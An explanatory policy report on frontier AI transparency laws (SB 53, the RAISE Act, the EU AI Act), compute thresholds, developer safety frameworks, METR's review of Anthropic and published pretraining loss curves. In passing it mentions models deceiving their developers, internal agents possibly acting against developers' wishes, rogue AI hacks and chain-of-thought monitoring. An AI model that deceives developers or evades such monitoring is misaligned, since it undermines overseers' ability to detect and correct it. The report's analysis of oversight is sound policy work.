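California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish a transparency report that gives the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, output formats, intended uses and restrictions on use. If the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, it must also publish a safety framework and add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the report.

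A competitor could not learn from any of these items how the developer saved compute. The developer does not even have to state the amount of compute that brought the model under the law.

The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets. It must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. Since the reports need not describe the model's design, this exemption matters mainly for the safety assessments.

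New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has the same 10^26 threshold, list of contents and right to redact as California's law.

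New York goes further by requiring large developers to register and name their main owners, and the state will publish a list of those that have registered. Registration was already open in November, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A company counts as a large frontier developer only if it has trained or started training a model with more than 10^26 operations, so its presence on the list will reveal that it has done so for at least one model, but not which one. The state office in charge may also add reporting requirements that it thinks would improve safety and transparency, so it could ask for compute figures without going back to the legislature.

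| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 for the strictest duties | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Design | Architecture, size, key choices and reasons | Not required | Not required |
| Training compute and energy | Both | Neither | Neither |
| Main audience | Regulators, on request | Public | Public |
| Trade secrets | Regulators may see them but must keep them confidential | Developer may redact them | Developer may redact them |
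| Source of a borrowed method | Not required | Not required | Not required |

### Do any of the rules require credit?

None of the three laws requires a developer to name the source of a method. The EU comes closest, because it asks for the reasons behind design choices. But a provider could fully explain a choice by writing that it compresses keys and values to save memory, without mentioning DeepSeek.

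The EU's documentation form has a field for any earlier general-purpose model that the provider modified. Under Commission guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Cursor says it used about three times Kimi K2.5's compute to turn it into Composer 2. A company in that position would have to name the original model if it followed the form.

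The Commission's template for the public summary of training content also requires providers to state whether they trained on AI-generated data, giving distillation as an example, and which models on the market produced it. A Chinese developer that sold a model in Europe after distilling Claude would therefore have to name Claude. A developer that had used fraudulent accounts to get Claude's answers is unlikely to disclose this, but it could be fined for a false summary.

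### How a compute threshold reacts to efficiency

The hypothetical developer with the new mixture-of-experts design cut its training run from 2×10^26 FLOP to 5×10^25, which took it from twice the California and New York threshold to half of it. The developer can now release an equally capable model without a transparency report. Its obligations in the EU don't change, because the new run is still five times the EU's threshold.

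The result also depends on how much of the saving the developer spends on a stronger model, which raises the run's effective compute.

| Choice | Training compute | Effective compute | Above 10^26 | Above 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old method | 2×10^26 | 2×10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| New method, same quality | 5×10^25 | 2×10^26 | No | Yes |
| New method, half the old compute | 10^26 | 4×10^26 | No | Yes |
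| New method, all the old compute | 2×10^26 | 8×10^26 | Yes | Yes |

In the third row, the developer has a considerably stronger model than before and fewer legal duties. However, both states define a frontier model as one trained with *more* than 10^26 operations, and they count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward that total. Even a little reinforcement learning after a pretraining run of exactly 10^26 operations would bring the model under the law.

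Other kinds of saving do not change the count. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers lowers the cost of a run but not the number of operations. A smaller KV cache makes no difference either, because neither state counts inference for customers. The count also leaves out failed experiments, so a developer could spend billions of dollars on research to find a recipe that needs only 9×10^25 FLOP and have to count just the final recipe.

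Thresholds are probably not why developers look for such recipes. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, while the design in this example saves about $340 million on a single run.

As methods improve, developers can train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold covers fewer of them. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates, developers could match a model that took 2×10^26 FLOP with 10^26 after about five months, and with 10^25 after about 20 months. Lowering California's threshold from 10^26 to the European level of 10^25 would therefore keep models of that capability covered for about 15 months longer.

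The EU Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when algorithms or hardware become more efficient, and lets it designate a model below the threshold whose capabilities are equivalent to those of models above it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators narrowed SB 53 in response to opponents by excluding models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

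SB 53 requires the department to consider whether outsiders could verify that a definition applies to a model. Outsiders can only guess how much compute a closed model was trained with. Revenue is easier to verify, at least for listed companies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, identifies which companies the rules should cover as one of the main choices California still faces.

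### Models made by distillation

New York's law originally counted a model as a frontier model if the developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from another frontier model, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The March amendments removed this clause. Neither state now has a special rule for distilled models, so a distilled model comes under either state's law only if its own training passes 10^26 operations.

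The old clause might have missed many of the cases that American developers complain about. At $15 per million tokens, the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax in February 2026 would have cost at most $4.9 million. Training the student model would probably have taken the total past $5 million, if that cost counted. But the teacher also had to be a frontier model, and Anthropic has since revealed that most of its 2026 models were below the 10^26 threshold. The clause could instead have covered some of Anthropic's own smaller models, if the company had distilled them from a model above the threshold.

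In the EU, a distilled model has the same documentation duties as any other general-purpose model. A recital of the Act also counts the generation of synthetic data as training compute. This would rarely make a difference. Even 325 billion tokens, the upper estimate for MiniMax, would take about 1.6×10^23 FLOP to generate with a model that uses 250 billion parameters per token. That would add 0.3 percent to a run of 5×10^25 FLOP. The recital does not mention the much larger compute used to train the teacher model.

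### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the clearest public evidence that efficiency is moving models below the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. On 4 December, the same day that *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published the company's loss curve, he said that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Anthropic uses, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, were trained with less compute than the threshold, and some with far less.

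He concluded that compute tracks progress less closely than people assume, because many recent gains came from better algorithms, and progress could speed up further as AI takes over more of the research, even if training runs hardly grow. He therefore thought regulators should look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research, as well as compute, which he still considered an important input.

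McCandlish also repeated a proposal Anthropic had been making since June, to lower the threshold for large developers from 10^26 to 10^25. The company had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53. He expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he acknowledged that it cannot see their figures. He accepted that the disclosure hurt Anthropic competitively but said the issue had become too important for secrecy.

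He gave no figure for any single model. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reports a clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that "most" leaves room for larger runs, and guessed that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most powerful models, took more than 10^26. Since McCandlish expects a threshold of 10^25 to cover more Claude models, some of the others presumably fall between 10^25 and 10^26.

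Anthropic had released a similar detail before, when it said in a note reproduced by Willison (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 would not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars. At the chip prices and speeds assumed for the hypothetical $450 million run, $20 million to $50 million would buy 0.9×10^25 to 2.2×10^25 FLOP. Even this early 2025 model may therefore have been above the threshold Anthropic now proposes.

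McCandlish attributed the gains to algorithms but, in IT之家's account, did not name any of them or say whether some had come from other companies, for example through DeepSeek's papers.

He also said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident involving Hugging Face outside the rules. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI either, and that state senator Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this a mistake. A lower threshold might not close such gaps. SB 53 requires a report only if an incident causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer in a way that makes such harm considerably more likely. A break-in that only exposes data could fall outside that definition, however much compute the model took.

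Critics had accused Anthropic of promoting regulation in its own interest long before this statement. In October 2025 David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, said it was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A lower threshold could help Anthropic by making more of its rivals produce the kind of paperwork it already produces. The claim to be more efficient than its peers also suits Anthropic, which had listed its shares only weeks earlier.

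But if that claim is true, the proposal would cover more of Anthropic's models than of anyone else's. It also wouldn't cover DeepSeek-V3, the rival model that first raised the question of cheap training, because training it took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of the proposed threshold. Training compute figures for each Claude model and a few competitors' models would show who would benefit.

Some readers were more worried about what the disclosure means for international agreements. backslashN argued that plans to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters assume that only such clusters can train dangerous models, and that this may soon stop being true. Nesov thought that depended on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities need, which the statement does not give.

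### Information that competitors already have

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) laid the groundwork for SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes the report's recommendations as balancing transparency and safety with innovation. That balance is easiest to strike for information that competitors already have. Former employees and shared suppliers can carry a method to rivals, within about a year if Mansfield's old finding holds for AI, but regulators and the public have no such channels. A developer that keeps a year-old method secret may therefore be hiding it mainly from regulators and the public rather than from competitors.

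A developer can reply that competitors often have only rumours. An official figure confirms which rumour was right and may save them an expensive test. Details that are harmless separately can also reveal something valuable when combined. After McCandlish's statement, Nesov lowered an estimate of how many parameters recent Claude Opus models use for each token from 650 billion to 450 billion, by combining the new limit on compute with prices and assumed profit margins. The estimate may be wrong, but Anthropic's competitors can make the same calculation with better information. The developer also permanently loses trade secret protection for what it discloses, even if it turns out that no competitor knew it.

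Cofone and Strandburg propose disclosing different things to different audiences. They argue that regulators can ordinarily require facts such as the characteristics of the training data and key design parameters without harming innovation. In the decision-making systems they write about, the design is rarely what a competitor would most want, but for a frontier model, the number of experts or the layout of the cache may be the innovation itself. Their approach works better for training compute, because a total in FLOP shows how much a developer saved but not how. The EU already requires developers to disclose more to regulators than to customers.

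California may soon ask developers to disclose more. In November 2026 the state government recommended independent testing at every stage of training and more transparency about AI systems that do AI research, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The announcement does not mention compute thresholds or the origin of methods. Inspectors who watch a training run would still learn how efficient it is, and the state would have to decide how much of that to publish.

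Without a legal duty, most developers publish little. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies an average of 41 points out of 100 in December 2025, down from 58 the year before. Some of the fall may come from changes in the questions and in the companies covered. IBM scored 95 and xAI 14, though both faced much the same laws. Training compute and training data were among the subjects on which the industry disclosed least.

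## How do safety frameworks and outside reviews treat efficiency gains and rivals' releases?

Frontier developers publish their own safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards their models need at each level of capability. A method borrowed from a rival can make a developer's next model capable enough to require new tests. Some frameworks also let a developer relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without them.

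### Effective compute as a trigger for tests

The earliest frameworks tied testing to effective compute, so both better methods and larger training runs could trigger tests. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of December 2023 called for tests after every twofold increase in effective compute. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for them after every fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, aimed for every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. Anthropic later switched to every six months because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of thoroughly, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

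If a developer borrows a method that doubles its efficiency and uses three times as much computing power for its next training run, its effective compute rises sixfold.

| Change since the last tests | Effective compute | OpenAI (2×) | Anthropic (4×) | Google DeepMind (6×) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed method only | 2× | New tests | None | None |
| Larger run only | 3× | New tests | None | None |
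| Both | 6× | New tests | New tests | New tests |

A rule based only on FLOP would count the threefold increase but not the rest. These triggers applied regardless of where the method came from, so a doubling copied from DeepSeek counted as much as one the developer had worked out alone.

The measurement was the weakness, because a method's gain can depend on the size of the training run and only the developer has the data. If its engineers tested the borrowed method in a small run and measured a gain of 1.3 instead of 2, they would calculate an increase of 3.9, just under Anthropic's trigger.

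As an example of a year of normal progress, Anthropic's policy describes threefold increases in both compute and algorithmic efficiency, which together increase effective compute ninefold. At that pace, the three triggers would have required tests about every four, eight and ten months.

### What replaced the triggers

In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its numerical trigger for testing. Its revised framework called for testing every frontier model the company planned to release, as well as agents used only internally if they were a substantial advance. Google DeepMind's February 2025 revision relied on periodic tests with alert thresholds set low enough to give warning before a model reached a dangerous capability.

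Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The version in force since 8 July requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that a model used internally poses significantly greater risks. The developer in the example would therefore have to judge how much more capable its new model was, and could not do so from a sixfold increase in effective compute alone.

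Efficiency still matters for one of the policy's most important thresholds, the automation of AI research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Cheaper inference could therefore take a model over the threshold without making it more capable. For example, if the AI workforce would cost eight times as much as the human one, a serving method that halved the AI cost would reduce that to four times, which is within the limit.

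The other way to cross the threshold is for AI to progress at twice its normal rate. In the policy's example, effective compute would grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold. If training compute still only tripled, methods would have to become 27 times more efficient.

Under this test, the doubling counts only if automated research plausibly caused a substantial part of it, rather than factors such as more staff or compute. A method from a rival's paper would speed up Anthropic's progress, but the company could reasonably classify it as one of the other factors. To do so accurately, it would need to know which improvements came from its own AI systems and which from competitors.

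### When a rival releases first

All three companies have allowed for the possibility that a competitor will be less careful. The table compares OpenAI's April 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's 2025 framework and two versions of Anthropic's policy.

| Framework | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | What it must say publicly |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, if this doesn't meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm and they remain stronger than the rival's | That it is making the change |
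| Anthropic, 2024 | A rival passes, or will soon pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | The overall level of risk from AI, including its own |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic's case for continuing depends partly on what others are doing | Continue development | How its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how this affected its decision |
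| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | Decide not to adopt some protections itself | Nothing specific to this case |

OpenAI's clause is the strictest because it requires both proof and a public acknowledgement, while Google DeepMind's is the loosest. Anthropic's current policy adds an internal check by requiring the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve the Risk Report if the comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to continue.

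Anthropic attributed the 2026 change to a collective action problem. It wrote that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was more critical, describing the result as dropping the promise not to release potentially unsafe models if someone else has already done so.

Cheaper training makes these clauses more likely to matter, because more developers can afford to build a model that reaches a danger threshold. An open-weight model would be the easiest to use as grounds for relaxing safeguards, because anyone can test what it can do and users can often remove its safeguards. OpenAI would find it much harder to confirm how well a closed rival's safeguards work.

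Some promises in Anthropic's policy also become stricter when competitors behave well or fall behind. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. That duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a rival's efficiency innovation could erase that lead. The duty might never apply if a rival hides how efficiently it trains, because Anthropic would then find it harder to have clear evidence of a lead.

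Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind is known to have used its clause. Anthropic still states in its policy that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones continue, has not arisen. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company judged that catastrophic risks from its models were low, so it did not need to argue that competitors were just as dangerous. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed about the level of risk. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both said in September that they had slowed some reinforcement learning to improve safety.

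### Comparison with a similarly safe model

The EU's code of practice lets a developer skip some of the required independent outside testing if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model with respect to a particular risk. The reference model must already have gone through the code's risk assessment with an acceptable result, or have been on the market before the code appeared.

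The reference model can belong to a rival, but the developer must know enough about its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The code assumes a developer has this knowledge of its own models and of any others for which it has all the necessary information, including the parameters. OpenAI could not use a Claude model as a reference just because its test scores were similar. Open weights from DeepSeek or Moonshot would give a developer more of the required information, but not everything about how a model was trained or what safeguards protect it in use.

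Developers will probably compare new models with their own older ones, and efficiency innovations can complicate that too. The comparison is valid only if the new model doesn't score meaningfully higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks and the developer knows of no difference that could raise the risk. A developer that uses a cheaper design to train an equally capable model might meet these conditions. If it spends the savings on a stronger model, the higher scores would rule out the comparison.

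### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published an outside study of how fast Anthropic, a closed developer, was improving its models and why. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

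According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models, but it did see their benchmark scores and the dates when most employees gained access to them. With those dates, METR could put models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as the public ones. Outsiders who follow only product launches would miss that part of the company's progress.

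METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate of progress compared with the earlier period |
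|---|---|
| Anthropic's index since October 2025 | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5× to 2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1× to 2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2×, with 1.3× or 3× unsurprising |

METR gave two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent acceleration look too large. Or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

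Chan and Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that METR could "confidently" rule out faster growth in training compute. Anthropic must therefore have got more out of its compute, through better algorithms, data or later training. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. The rest could include methods learned from rivals, but readers cannot check because METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress. Even the AI share could include rivals' ideas that Claude found in papers or helped to implement.

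The assessment also showed that Anthropic's public and private accounts differed. In the public August Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall, and that the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed their early warning threshold.

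The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. But under Anthropic's policy, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold counts as "highly capable", which triggers the promises about competitors and requires an outside review if the public Risk Report has significant redactions. A reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was further from those duties than its private analysis suggested.

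### The redactions

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wrote that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redactions included important intermediate measures, the estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

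The company had set out its general position three weeks earlier in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It wrote that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors and some, "like compute or training information", was commercially sensitive. It said it would instead give evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

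There is a good argument for this, because a competitor could benefit from a figure even if it did not describe a method. If METR had reported that most of the acceleration came from one stage of training, rivals could have moved staff and compute into that stage and skipped a long search. METR's main worry was that AI-driven acceleration could compound, and an informative public report might have spread the acceleration to developers with weaker safeguards. Amodei had called in September for the industry to slow down, so helping competitors speed up would have worked against his proposal.

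However, Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and it would have had a reason to redact the same information even if it cared only about its profits. Outsiders cannot tell which motive led to any particular redaction. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. Secrecy does more harm in that situation, because other experts might have drawn different conclusions from the same data.

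Before the assessment appeared, Cotra had objected more generally that the science of measuring loss-of-control risk is too young for evaluators to simply verify a company's claims, the way an auditor checks accounts against settled standards. Researchers cannot develop such standards if they have to rely on private judgements, so an evaluator that confirms a doubling without showing its evidence does little to help them.

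METR also depended on Anthropic's cooperation. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review this person's work.

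METR has criticised Anthropic's work despite these pressures. METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. It criticised the small sample and framing of a staff survey, and said the argument did not account for the chance that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Anthropic still chose METR as an evaluator for the autumn, so it probably did not want only favourable reviews.

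Heavy redaction isn't inevitable either. METR wrote in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that redacted information had not been important to its conclusions except where it noted otherwise. But METR was examining whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The autumn assessment was meant to explain why Anthropic was improving so fast, and a good explanation is itself valuable to competitors.

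Within a month of the assessment, Anthropic changed its view of what it could safely publish. It released its loss curve, and McCandlish made his disclosure about training compute, although the company had said in October that it could not share such information. The December figures may not overlap with what Anthropic removed from METR's report, but they suggest that it could have published some general measures of efficiency without revealing a method.

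### What developers could disclose about internal models

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers report more systematically on models that do important work inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if customers can use the same models. The reports would cover the models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

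Several of the proposed items would help outsiders follow the pace of research. Developers would state how their internal models relate to public ones, how the internal models score on tests of research and coding, and what share of internal inference they use. Developers would also report how long these models work without human direction and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.

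Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that some of this could help competitors. Information about a model family might reveal a new pretraining run long before release, and a visible shift of compute towards internal research could push rivals to do the same. They suggest publishing sensitive details after a short delay or as normalised figures, which show changes relative to a baseline without giving actual amounts. Regulators and evaluators bound by confidentiality agreements would receive the rest.

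A normalised figure could have filled part of the gap in METR's report. For example, Anthropic could have stated that its algorithmic efficiency had grown 1.8 times as fast as in the previous year, without naming a method or a stage of training. Competitors would have learned that large gains were possible, which has some value, but they could already learn that from METR's overall conclusion.

Staff productivity figures are a poor measure of overall progress. Charnock and colleagues cite an average fourfold gain that Anthropic reported among employees using its Mythos Preview model, but METR later estimated a gain of about twofold in the company's overall progress. Anthropic cautions in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity does not necessarily double the rate of progress, since research also depends on compute and other inputs.

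A developer could answer every question on the proposal's list without saying which of its efficient methods came from a rival. Evaluators with METR's level of access could ask about this and publish a rough figure, such as the fraction of a year's efficiency gains that began with other companies' published work. Anthropic would need the same information to decide whether automated research or someone else's paper had caused a doubling in its progress.

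## Why did OpenAI and Anthropic publish their pretraining loss?

Closed developers have usually kept their pretraining loss secret. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures for 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he conceded that they gave competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify that. On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's curve and wrote that he was "responding in kind".

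### How to calculate the loss

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate pretraining loss, also reported as log-perplexity. Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token, then average the results.

Suppose a model reads a short line of code and gives the four correct tokens probabilities of 80, 50, 40 and 25 percent. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.22, 0.69, 0.92 and 1.39, which average 0.80. Perplexity is e raised to that average, or about 2.2, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

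OpenAI has tracked pretraining loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). OpenAI measures it on internal code that it keeps out of training. The loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to 0.76 with GPT-6.2 Astra, so the typical (geometric mean) probability a model gave to the correct token rose from 37 to 47 percent.

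Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 with Claude 1 to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2. These losses are lower than OpenAI's, but that doesn't mean Claude predicts code better than OpenAI's models. Anthropic tests on its own code, which may be more or less repetitive than OpenAI's, and the companies divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict the same file equally well, each with a total loss of 800, a model that splits the file into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, and one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.62. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Kaplan therefore told readers to compare only the shapes of the two curves.

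### The two curves

The table shows some of the figures from 机器之心's Chinese-language article *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), which takes them mostly from Kaplan's charts. The last column is the score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures the finished model rather than the base model.

| Model | Loss on its developer's own code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
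| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| OpenAI internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | – |
| Claude 1 | 0.313 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

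Between their first and latest released models, OpenAI's loss fell by 23 percent and Anthropic's by 24 percent. Percentages are fairer to compare than levels because a consistent difference in tokens cancels out, but they still can't be used to rank the companies. Some of any codebase is unpredictable even to a perfect model, and nobody knows how much of either company's loss comes from that part.

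Both companies also revealed models they had not released. In August, Anthropic had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as that of Fable 5.2, which it released on 9 November. Rivals can now estimate that Anthropic's pretraining was about three months ahead of its products.

### Why did OpenAI's loss start to fall faster?

METR analysed OpenAI's figures two days after they appeared. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) describes a fit with two straight lines that excludes the unreleased model. In that fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain because there are so few models after February, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly four to ten.

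In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) thought METR should have considered a more ordinary explanation, in which OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the improvements it had accumulated and then trained larger models on computing power it already had. OpenAI was widely believed to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. gw called this explanation the hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it was definitely true.

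Anthropic's curve, published later, gives this reading some support. Between Claude 1 in March 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From April 2026 to the internal model of November, it fell at a rate of 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times as fast. If the comparison ends with Fable 5.2 instead, following METR's exclusion of unreleased models, the recent rate is only 0.022. These rates are calculated from a few endpoints, but they suggest that much of OpenAI's sudden acceleration was particular to OpenAI. If the backlog theory is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly in 2027 as the accumulated improvements run out, unless new research replaces them.

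If gw is right, the curve doesn't reliably show when OpenAI found its methods. A drop in March 2026 could come from an idea its researchers had in 2024, or from one they read in a DeepSeek paper that year. Outsiders therefore can't infer who borrowed what by matching the drops to the dates of rivals' publications.

The philosopher Toby Ord raised another possibility, that the shape of the curve is partly an artefact. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may have improved more than their general ability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this explanation but notes that OpenAI admitted its test set was small. He also relays a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of open-weight models on code,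 web text and miscellaneous data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, which counts against Ord's explanation.

### Pachocki's case for common limits

Pachocki argues that most techniques developers use merely harness intelligence that comes from the simpler process of training a model to compress, or equivalently predict, a huge amount of text. When a model gets better at this, it may gain abilities that nobody trained it for or thought to test. A model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further "transformative capabilities" at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 but writes that he does not know what they will be.

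If he is right about that, developers need a measure that works before they know what to test for. Benchmarks become useless once models score close to 100 percent, and Pachocki considers them open to interpretation and easy to game. Loss avoids the first problem and summarises broad ability in one number. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so they have a warning while they can still prepare. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects efficiency innovations, because a method that produces a better model from the same computation lowers it.

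Pachocki expects current methods of checking models to work less well as loss falls. He therefore proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he gives a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of a sufficient milestone. Developers currently use that method, reading the reasoning a model writes out before answering, as one way to watch for misbehaviour.

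The proposal leaves little time for negotiation. At METR's recent rate, OpenAI's released models would go from 0.761 to 0.70 in about five months, compared with nearly three years at the earlier rate.

According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Pachocki names four difficulties with relying on loss: comparing companies, connecting a loss figure to practical tests, accounting for progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. Larsen and colleagues consider the comparison problem solvable, because a third party could build a single test set for all companies. They add that Pachocki does not say in his post who would judge whether a developer had kept to a limit.

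### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan accepts loss as a research tool and an early warning, and would keep it among the measures developers track, but he objects to basing a limit on it.

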